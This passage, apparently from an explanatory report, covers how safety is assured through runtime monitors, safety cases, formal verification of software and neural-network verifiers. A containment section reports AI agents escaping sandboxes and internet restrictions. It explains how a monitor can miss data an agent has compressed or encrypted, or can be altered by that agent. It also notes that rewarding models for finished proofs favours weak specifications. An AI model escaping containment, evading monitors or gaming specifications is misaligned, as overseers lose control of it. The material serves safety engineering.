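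The remaining assumptions are physical. The motors must be no stronger than stated, the brakes no weaker, and the sensors accurate and prompt. If the height reading arrives 0.2 seconds late, the untrusted controller has 0.3 seconds to do harm instead of 0.1, and the margin needed at the same speed grows from 0.94 to 2.06 metres.

Some designs correct dangerous commands instead of switching controllers. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for laboratories in which an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. The designer writes a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, and a filter limits how fast its value may fall. If a reactor must stay below 80 °C, the function can be 80 minus the temperature, and the rule might limit heating to a tenth of that value per second. The limit is then 1 degree per second at 70 °C and 0.1 at 79 °C. If the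 AI system requests 3 degrees per second at 70 °C, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted command, 1 degree per second. The method still requires that recovery is possible. If a reaction heats itself faster than the cooling can remove the heat, eventually no available command will satisfy the rule.

### Where the monitor runs out

All of this requires that somebody can specify the states to avoid, called the unsafe set, and that the monitor can observe them in time. Aircraft separation meets this requirement fairly well. The hazard is that two aircraft get too close, radar and transponders measure their positions, and engineers know how quickly an aircraft can turn. If two aircraft are closing at 1,000 feet per second and the fallback needs 20 seconds to open a safe gap, it must take over while they are more than 20,000 feet apart. The analyst must also assume a limit on what the other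 aircraft will do.

Observation becomes harder when the monitor relies on another neural network to perceive the world. A car's monitor may have a verified rule for stopping before the car reaches pedestrians, but still depend on a learned component to locate them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend translating a network's output into an explicit list of objects, positions and uncertainties that a monitor can check, and requiring the network to report "unknown" in conditions it cannot handle. They warn against treating that list as the truth, because errors in perception carry over into it. A proof that relies on the list therefore also relies on the network.

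Timing causes problems even in a laboratory. *Safe-SDL* notes that barrier functions assume continuous observation and control, whereas laboratory equipment receives separate instructions and reports back after carrying them out, so the state can drift in between. The paper proposes reserving the equipment, simulating each operation, checking the predicted result against the constraints, and only then carrying out the operation under observation. This check can miss a violation if the simulation is inaccurate.

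When an agent acts through a computer, a monitor can enforce some limits completely, such as refusing any payment above a set amount or any deletion outside the project folder, because it checks every request before anything happens. The fallback is usually easier than a drone's, because the program can decline the request and leave everything as it was. But refusing is not always safe. Stopping halfway through moving a database can leave customers' accounts unusable, and a later refusal cannot recall a message that has already been sent.

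A simple monitor cannot test for some other hazards. A program can recognise a customer file by its name or contents, but may miss it once the agent has summarised, compressed or encrypted it. When the agent requests to run a downloaded script, the monitor receives one harmless-looking line, but the harm may depend on a page of code in the script. A designer can use another language model to judge such requests, but that model is not a simple verified monitor and may make the same mistakes as the agent. The agent may also run on the same machine as its monitor and be able to alter the monitor, whereas the drone cannot rewrite the rule about the ceiling.

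Real containment has failed in such ways. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. "The agent cannot reach the internet" is a good design-level claim because it is simple and checkable, but in this case it was false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an incident in July in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a host for AI models, and concludes from it that developers should not rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment). OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes, so the design argument now rests partly on testing.

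### Safety cases

Any real system needs several of these arguments, along with proofs, tests and facts about how people will use it, and a safety case combines them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims (statements that are true or false), evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the drone, the top claim is that it never hits the ceiling. The argument is the one about successive checks, and the evidence is a proof of the monitor, measurements of the brakes and tests of the height sensor.

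*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* sets three requirements for such a case. An independent reviewer must be able to check it with much less effort than it took to build. It must be complete, with every assumption either justified or plainly listed for someone else to deal with. It must also be sound, which rules out, for example, claiming that a procedure is fully correct because it passed some tests, or assuming without reason that parts fail independently.

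A convincing case for one system can be worthless for another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8 was acceptable because it had performed well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots were not told about, and fatal accidents followed. The reuse of earlier software in Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 relied on the same flawed inference from one system to another.

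Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems undermine what the classical cases relied on. Developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them in advance. Evaluators often have no correct answers to compare with, so they argue instead that the system is no worse than what it replaces. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it. Such a change affects some arguments much more than others. Test results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one, but a mail system that refuses unapproved recipients does so whichever model makes the request.

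### What standards accept

Standards for conventional software mostly specify what work developers should do and what records they should keep. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sets more objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences. At its strictest level, developers must trace the code to requirements and test every condition in every decision the program makes. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* criticised the previous version, DO-178B, because this testing was extremely expensive and studies had not confirmed its benefits. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of the tests with formal proof.

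A trained network can meet these rules without achieving their purpose. The code that runs a ReLU network contains essentially one decision, whether a sum is positive, and a single input that produces both positive and negative sums can exercise both outcomes. The developers would then have covered the code but learned almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

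The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned component, manage its training data and build an argument that the result is safe. The document is a publicly available specification, which is provisional and ranks below a full international standard.

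Aviation has guidance but no finished standard yet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers on "learning assurance", which extends the discipline of DO-178C to data collection and training. The 2024 edition covers systems that assist a person or work with one. In 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues described the joint standard from the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development. In their reading, the aviation documents and the research on spacecraft have converged on placing a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits and a human supervisor. They have an interest in that reading, because they work for a company whose product follows the same pattern. They also report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 assessment, expects models based on physics, not learned ones, in roles that matter for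 safety. They concede that the documents differ greatly in status and do not amount to one certification regime.

A regulator can therefore accept a learned component most easily when its safety does not depend on what the component learned. No comparable standard exists for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI, a UK government body, set out practices that it hopes could later inform formal standards, and said it did not wish to impose requirements.

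### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that frontier developers should explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Development is included because an agent can do damage during training if it has tools and a way out of its training environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and automatic graders reward its successes. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability.

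The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part of OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should clean their training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in the tasks. They should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model under training, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can later edit them. A live monitor should detect misbehaviour, alert a member of staff and automatically pause the run before harm results. The pause is runtime assurance with stopping as the fallback, so the recovery condition also applies to it. It prevents a leak only if the monitor detects the misbehaviour before the data have left. OpenAI asks for a monitor with high recall, meaning one that misses few cases. Recall is a statistical property that has to be measured. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training.

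The blogger thezvi praises the list but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. thezvi objects to listing risks one by one, a familiar weakness of hazard analysis, and argues that OpenAI should count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Ordinary safety engineering supports the second point, since each fuse that blew on a Therac-20 was a warning about the software. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, criticises the company's practice more broadly. He wants the layers of redundancy and slow planning found in nuclear plants, which he says AI companies lack.

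Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes plans under which a company halts development only if outside auditors reject its safety case for deploying a model. He argues that thieves could steal a dangerous model before anyone deploys it, and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. In his view, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under strong commercial pressure, and companies would continue dangerously with the auditors' approval. Kroll and colleagues describe the same failure in older industries, where organisations came to perform risk management for its own sake.

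Westover's claim about theory is strongest for arguments that rest on the model's own good behaviour. A case that rests on containment is easier to state and audit. A model without a network connection cannot attack a distant company, whatever its capabilities, and a reviewer can check that there is no connection. But people want frontier models for work that needs access to files, mail and the internet. By November 2026 OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and was relying mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training. It also said that alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as people intend, matters more as a model gains broader access. Each new permission removes a premise from the containment argument, and the developer has to replace it with evidence about what the model will do.

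## What can be proved about conventional software?

Many design arguments depend on a program being correct. The drone stays below the ceiling only if its monitor's code applies the switching rule correctly, and a mail system protects customer records only if its check on recipients works. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program people wrote line by line meets its specification on every input in a stated set.

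### One argument for every run

A test covers one run. A proof can cover any number of runs because it uses letters in place of particular values, as in algebra. Loops are the main difficulty, since the number of steps depends on the input. Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CONVER*, illustrate the standard solution with a program that adds up the whole numbers below n:

```
sum = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
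    sum = sum + i
    i = i + 1
```

The postcondition, which must hold when the program ends, is sum = n(n − 1)/2. The precondition, which must hold when it starts, is that n is a whole number from 0 to 65,536. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time the computer reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that sum = i(i − 1)/2 and i ≤ n. The proof has four steps:

- At the start, i and sum are both 0, and 0 × (−1)/2 = 0, so the invariant holds.
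- Suppose it holds at the top of the loop and i < n, so that the computer makes another pass. Adding i to the sum gives i(i − 1)/2 + i = i(i + 1)/2. The program then increases i by 1, which makes the invariant true for the new i.
- The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. The invariant says that i ≤ n, so i = n and the postcondition holds.
- The loop does stop, because n − i shrinks by 1 on every pass.

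This argument is equally long for n = 3 and n = 60,000. It needs an upper limit on n because computers commonly store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647. The sum for n = 65,536 is 2,147,450,880, which fits, but the sum for n = 65,537 is too large. Someone who assumed that the computer could store whole numbers of any size could prove the postcondition for every n, but the real program would still give wrong answers for n above 65,536.

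Some programs, such as operating systems, are meant to run forever. For these, engineers look for an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. The drone proof, which went from one check to the next, had the same form. Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. Once it is found, a computer can easily check the steps.

### Three ways to look for a proof

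A model checker explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates the specification. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there, which helps engineers find the mistake. The main obstacle is the number of states. Ten components with ten states each have 10 billion combinations, and an eleventh component multiplies that by ten. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes ways to shrink the search, such as ignoring irrelevant detail or skipping provably equivalent states, but these methods do not stop the growth in general. Bounded model checking follows each loop for only a fixed number of passes. With a limit of 100, it would establish the result above only for n up to 100.

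Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with approximations, such as ranges. If x is between 0 and 10, then x + 5 is between 5 and 15. The approximation includes every possible value and may include impossible ones, so a result of "no error" is reliable but an alarm may be false. For example, an analyser that keeps only ranges will calculate that x − x is between −10 and 10, and will warn that dividing by x − x + 1 might mean dividing by zero. Engineers have used the method to prove simple properties of large programs. In 2003 the Astrée analyser proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of code, was free of run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero.

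For a machine-checked proof, a person writes the argument in the language of a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, and a small program checks every step. This method can handle infinitely many states and far more intricate properties than the other two, but somebody has to supply the argument. Donaldson says people writing such proofs never know how close they are to the end, because a minor step may turn out to need new machinery that affects everything built on it.

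### What Rice's theorem rules out

Model checking may run out of time, abstract interpretation gives false alarms, and proof assistants need outside help. No method can avoid all such limitations, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of what they compute and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

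No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs the number 7. If one existed, it could be used to find out whether any program P ends. A new program would run P with its output switched off and then output 7, so it would output 7 if and only if P ends. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether every program ends.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always settles such questions correctly for all programs. It still allows proofs about particular programs, especially those written to be proved. For example, the seL4 team proved that every call to their kernel terminates, although Turing showed that termination is undecidable in general. The theorem also allows a sound but incomplete verifier, which sometimes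 answers "don't know".

The theorem does not strictly apply to a computer with finite memory, because a verifier could in principle list all its states. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so this exception makes little practical difference.

The theorem matters for an agent that downloads scripts and requests permission to run them. No monitor can correctly classify every possible script as harmful or harmless. A monitor can instead refuse any script it cannot prove harmless, if the agent's owner accepts that it will also refuse some harmless ones.

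### seL4: an operating-system kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* how they proved that the C code meets its specification.

The team worked with three layers: an abstract specification of what each call to the kernel should achieve, a more detailed specification that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code. They proved that each lower layer can do only what the layer above it permits. Their model lets users' programs do anything, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, get stuck in an endless loop or be compromised by an attacker who sends it malformed requests.

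The seL4 proof required more than 150 invariants, some as simple as "the idle thread is always idle" and others connecting distant parts of memory. Proving these invariants took about 80% of the work on the step between the two specifications. The complete proof has 200,000 lines. It took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Of those 20 person-years, 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

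The cost of seL4 was about $350 per line of code, according to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), or roughly $3 million in all. Klein and colleagues compare their effort with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of security certification. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million and, in their view, give far less assurance.

Before serious work began on the proof about the C code, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers had started moving it to another type of processor. They had found 16 defects, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but they were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. On one processor, for instance, the value 255 meant that no interrupt was waiting, but one line of the code checked for 0 instead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to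 testing, because nobody had run a large testing campaign, but it shows how much ordinary use can miss.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and left out 1,200 lines of start-up code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved that the binary code that runs on the processor correctly implements the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules on which program may access what.

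### Size and change

Few programs are as small as seL4. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of large verification projects, reports that verification with a proof assistant is feasible for systems of around 10,000 lines. It also reports that the length of a proof in seL4 grows with the square of the length of the property, so a property ten times as long needs a proof about 100 times as long. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* therefore recommends building a system from small modules that the kernel keeps apart. Engineers can then verify each module separately, so ten modules need about ten times the work of one.

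Updating a proof after the program changes can take little work or a great deal. When the seL4 team added a call that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took one person less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and proving the kernel correct again took about a person-year.

More automatic tools have a different weakness. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, a programmer states what each part of the program should do and the verifier searches for the proof. According to Donaldson, just renaming a variable can make a previously successful search fail. Amazon's engineers have reported that this fragility delayed releases of a verified program.

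### CompCert and the random tests

A proof about C code is of little use if the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor, makes mistakes. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote a compiler called CompCert and a machine-checked proof that its translations behave as the original C programs should. The proof covers programs that CompCert translates successfully and that perform no operation the rules of C leave undefined. Donaldson puts the project at 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof.

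Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared their output. If one compiler's version gave different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong, so nobody had to work out the right answer in advance. Csmith had to generate programs with only one correct meaning, which was difficult because C has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which compilers may legitimately produce different results.

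In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a program so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had mistranslations too, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover. The researchers found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, which rework a program between reading it and producing the final code. They found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time, according to their conclusion quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations at all.

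This is good evidence that the proof prevented real mistakes, since the same tests found mistakes in other compilers. But a compiler can pass random tests without a proof. A few years later, after developers had fixed many of the reported bugs, GCC and another ordinary compiler, Clang, each translated a million random programs without a detected error. CompCert's proof also covers programs that the tests never tried, such as those with recursive functions (functions that call themselves), which Csmith could not generate in 2011.

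### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even when messages arrive late or out of order. The systems had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof. The researchers found 16 bugs:

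| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and failed when only part of it arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | A verifier could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |

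One of the eleven bugs in the connecting code let a client hide a second command inside the name of the item it was requesting, and the server ran that command. Another bug made a server apply a duplicated message twice and overwrite new data with old.

None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found that such bugs were common in mature systems without proofs, so the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered. The researchers caution that they studied only three systems, all research prototypes.

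The bugs came from connecting code, tools and specifications that amounted to a few hundred lines in a typical system, so testers could concentrate on those parts. The researchers built tests for them that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Commercial verification tools have faults, as research prototypes do. Donaldson and his colleagues used random tests to find bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies rely on before manufacturing a chip. Some of these bugs let a tool "prove" that two different designs were equivalent, but Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs pose much danger in practice.

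### What a proof is about

Some computer scientists have doubted that proofs of programs are worth having. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people have read its proof, discussed it and used the result. They thought proofs of programs were too long and tedious for anyone to do this. In a passage that Donaldson quotes, they wrote that the discontinuous nature of programming "sounds the death knell for verification". They also argued that real programs keep changing, and that there is no reason to expect a changed program to be easier to verify than the original.

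Proof assistants largely answer the first objection. Nobody needs to read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, because Isabelle can produce a version that a small, independent program checks. People still have to read the specification and the list of assumptions. The second objection is now the stronger one. One small change to seL4 took a person-year of work, though some of the team's other changes took much less.

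James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raised a more basic objection. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a physical machine behaves. The usual reply is that engineers accept the same limit when they calculate the stresses in a bridge. They reason about a model and check separately that the bridge resembles it. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that verification can never be absolute, and they list their assumptions.

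Fetzer was right about the limit, and it matters in practice. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let a program read protected memory through side effects of the techniques that make the processor faster. Conventional processor models left out those side effects, so a proof based on such a model could not have ruled out these attacks. Proofs are still useful because they replace doubt about thousands of lines of code with doubt about a shorter list of assumptions, which engineers can test.

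A proof also depends on the specification. Klein and colleagues accept that their specification may not describe what users expect, and that a cynic could say they have only shown their code to have the same bugs as the specification. But they point out that the specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice a mistake in it. Such mistakes are easy to make. The program at the start of this section adds up the numbers below n, so someone who wanted n included would get 45 instead of 55 for n = 10, even though the proof is correct.

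Many of the properties people want from software also depend on things outside the program. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* observes that the critical property of a radiotherapy machine is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose. An engineer can prove that the code calculates the beam settings correctly, but needs further assumptions about the beam, the equipment and the operator to conclude anything about the dose the patient receives. The safety case should state these assumptions.

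### Proofs written by language models

Language models suit this kind of work because a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it, and the only loss is time. After twelve years working on formal methods, Donaldson turned mainly to random testing because he could not make proofs work for large programs. He says models became markedly better at writing proofs in late 2025. With their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He also cites growing evidence that models can repair proofs after a program changes, which would weaken De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's second objection.

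CONVER, a tool built by Pirzada and colleagues, is an example of this division of labour. A person provides a C program and states a property that the whole program should have. A language model then writes a contract for each function, consisting of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of what the function may change. ESBMC, an ordinary verifier, checks that each function obeys its contract and that the contracts together imply the property. The model loosens a contract if its function breaks it, and tightens the contracts if they are too weak to imply the property. The tool stops after at most ten rounds, even if the checks still fail.

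The researchers tried this on five sets of programs. The ranges in the table come from different settings, including different language models.

| Type of program | Number of programs | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple C programs | 45 | 82–96% |
| Simple programs translated from Lingua Franca, a language for systems that react to events | 17 | 82–88% |
| Harder programs from the same source | 24 | 67% |
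| Programs with difficult loops or recursion | 11 | 55–64% |
| Parsers for security certificates | 6 | 33–50% |

The last result means that the tool verified only two or three of the six parsers, which are the programs closest to everyday software. The results suggest that success falls as programs become more complex, but they come from small test sets and one tool, so they do not show the most that language models can do. Donaldson expects models to help most with writing proofs and building tools. He is less sure that they will help automatic verifiers handle very large numbers of states, since a clever model does not reduce that number.

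In CONVER, a bad contract cannot make a false property look proven, because the verifier checks every contract and a person chose the property. This protection disappears if a model also writes the overall specification. For example, if someone asks for a program that sorts a list, the model might specify only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and the proof is trivial. Rewarding a model for finished proofs will tend to favour weak specifications, because they are the easiest to satisfy.

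People can test a specification before relying on it by checking that it rejects wrong results. A specification of sorting should reject an empty list as the result of sorting 3, 1, 2, but one that only requires the output to be in order would accept it. Donaldson thinks that reviewing and testing specifications matters more now that models write proofs. Somebody still has to know which results are wrong, which is easy for sorting but much harder for an agent that handles a company's mail.

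Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims to prove the correctness of software that runs language models for many users at once. The specification is unusually clear, because a model's weights and the preceding text determine exactly what the network should calculate at each step. If the project succeeds, users will know that the software performs that calculation correctly, even when it takes shortcuts to save time. The proof would not show that the calculation leads to safe behaviour, because that depends on the weights, which programmers do not write.

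## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Neural-network verifiers treat a trained network as one long formula with fixed weights. An engineer supplies a set X of permitted inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs. The verifier must either prove that no input in X produces an output in U, or find an input that does. For an ACAS Xu network, X could contain every encounter in which the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, and U could contain every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

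Rice's theorem does not prevent verification here, because an ordinary network runs through its layers once and stops. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so if linear inequalities describe X and U, a verifier that works through all the pieces will eventually settle the question, but this can take too long.

### Bounds on a network with two nodes

Consider a network with two hidden nodes and the output

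y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

where x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The specification is that y never exceeds 3.

The simplest method of proof is to calculate the range of values each node can take, layer by layer, as abstract interpretation does for conventional programs. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so each node holds a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This range is too wide to prove that y is at most 3, although the true maximum is 2. If both sums are positive, y is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals that sum, which is also at most 2.

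The range is too wide because it comes from adding two maximum values that cannot occur together: x1 + x2 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and x1 − x2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1. The verifier can reduce this error by splitting the inputs at x2 = 0. When x2 is between 0 and 1, x1 + x2 is at most 2 and x1 − x2 is at most 1, so y is at most 3. When x2 is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap and y is again at most 3. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete.

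Thinner slices give tighter bounds. With slices of width w, the verifier can prove that y is at most 2 + w, so it needs 200 slices to prove that y is at most 2.01, and no number of slices will prove that y is at most 2. Slicing also takes much more computation as inputs are added. Cutting each of five inputs into 200 slices would produce 320 billion boxes to check.

### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

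A better method keeps track of how each node depends on the inputs. Suppose a node's sum z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of ReLU(z) has a bend at zero, but it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Replacing the bend with straight lines above and below it is called linear relaxation. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so each node is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two limits gives

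y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the specification without splitting, because x2 cancels out. For a lower limit, the verifier can use ReLU(z) ≥ αz, which holds for any slope α from 0 to 1. A program can therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest result without risking a false proof.

Some nodes need no relaxation. In the same small network, with inputs between 0 and 1, x1 + x2 is never negative, so the node passes it on unchanged. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and calls such a node stable. A smaller set of inputs usually makes more nodes stable, which is one reason properties of small regions are easier to prove.

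To prove that y is at most 2 in the original example, the verifier has to split on the nodes themselves. If x1 + x2 is negative or zero, its node is 0, so y equals the other node, which is at most 2. If x1 + x2 is positive, the relaxed bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is also positive, y = 2x1, and otherwise y = x1 + x2. Neither can exceed 2, so these three cases complete the proof.

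Branch-and-bound automates this procedure:

1. Compute a bound for the current region. If it excludes every unsafe output, the region is finished.
2. Otherwise, search the region for an actual counterexample, and stop if there is one.
3. If neither step settles the region, split it and repeat the procedure on each part.

Verifiers tend to split the inputs when the network has only a few, as in ACAS Xu, and to split the nodes when the input is a photograph with thousands of values.

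### Why the worst case is hard

Once the verifier fixes which ReLU nodes are on (passing on their sums) and which are off (returning zero), the network is linear. A standard technique called linear programming can then quickly determine whether any input with that on-off pattern produces an unsafe output. But one ACAS Xu network has up to 2^300 patterns, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 10^73 years to check that many.

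Branch-and-bound usually avoids most of these cases, but no known method avoids them every time. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is real, but a method that always settled the question quickly would also give a fast method for every other NP-complete problem. Nobody has found a fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

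Verifying a neural network can require solving a logic puzzle. Suppose that a, b and c are switches with the value 1 (on) or 0 (off), and a rule requires that a is on, b is off or c is on. The node ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if the switches break the rule and 0 if they satisfy it. A network with one such node for each rule can add up the broken rules. If the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the network can use two more nodes for each switch to add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to the total. In that range, this expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The total can therefore be zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier has to solve the puzzle to determine whether zero is possible.

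*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 100 verification problems built on this principle, with up to 100 switches each. The organisers know which half of the puzzles have solutions, so they can use the set to find faulty verifiers. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

The difficulty of proving a property also depends on how the network is written, even if its outputs stay the same. A node whose sum z is always positive is stable and needs no split. But z equals ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c for any constant c, so two nodes can replace the original one, and both are unstable if z can fall on either side of c. Another set of problems in the competition comes from a program called Relusplitter, which destabilises nodes to make the same property harder to prove.

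### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

When Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017, specialised verifiers could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method of linear programming. Simplex starts with values that break some of the limits on the variables and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU node by two variables, one for its sum and one for its output, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations along with the broken limits, and splits a node into its on and off cases only when it has to.

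This was enough to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, such as that they always give "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never give it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. Proving a property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has tested verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It proved the property in 1,982 problems and found counterexamples in 1,182, settling 3,164 in total (94%). *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and *The 6th International Verification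 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) report that it also won in 2024 and 2025.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent based on a language model. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 1,551 by searching for counterexamples and then trying linear relaxation without splitting, so nearly half of the problems don't need the more advanced methods.

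The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

| Networks | Weights and biases in each | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
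| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object recognition from a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

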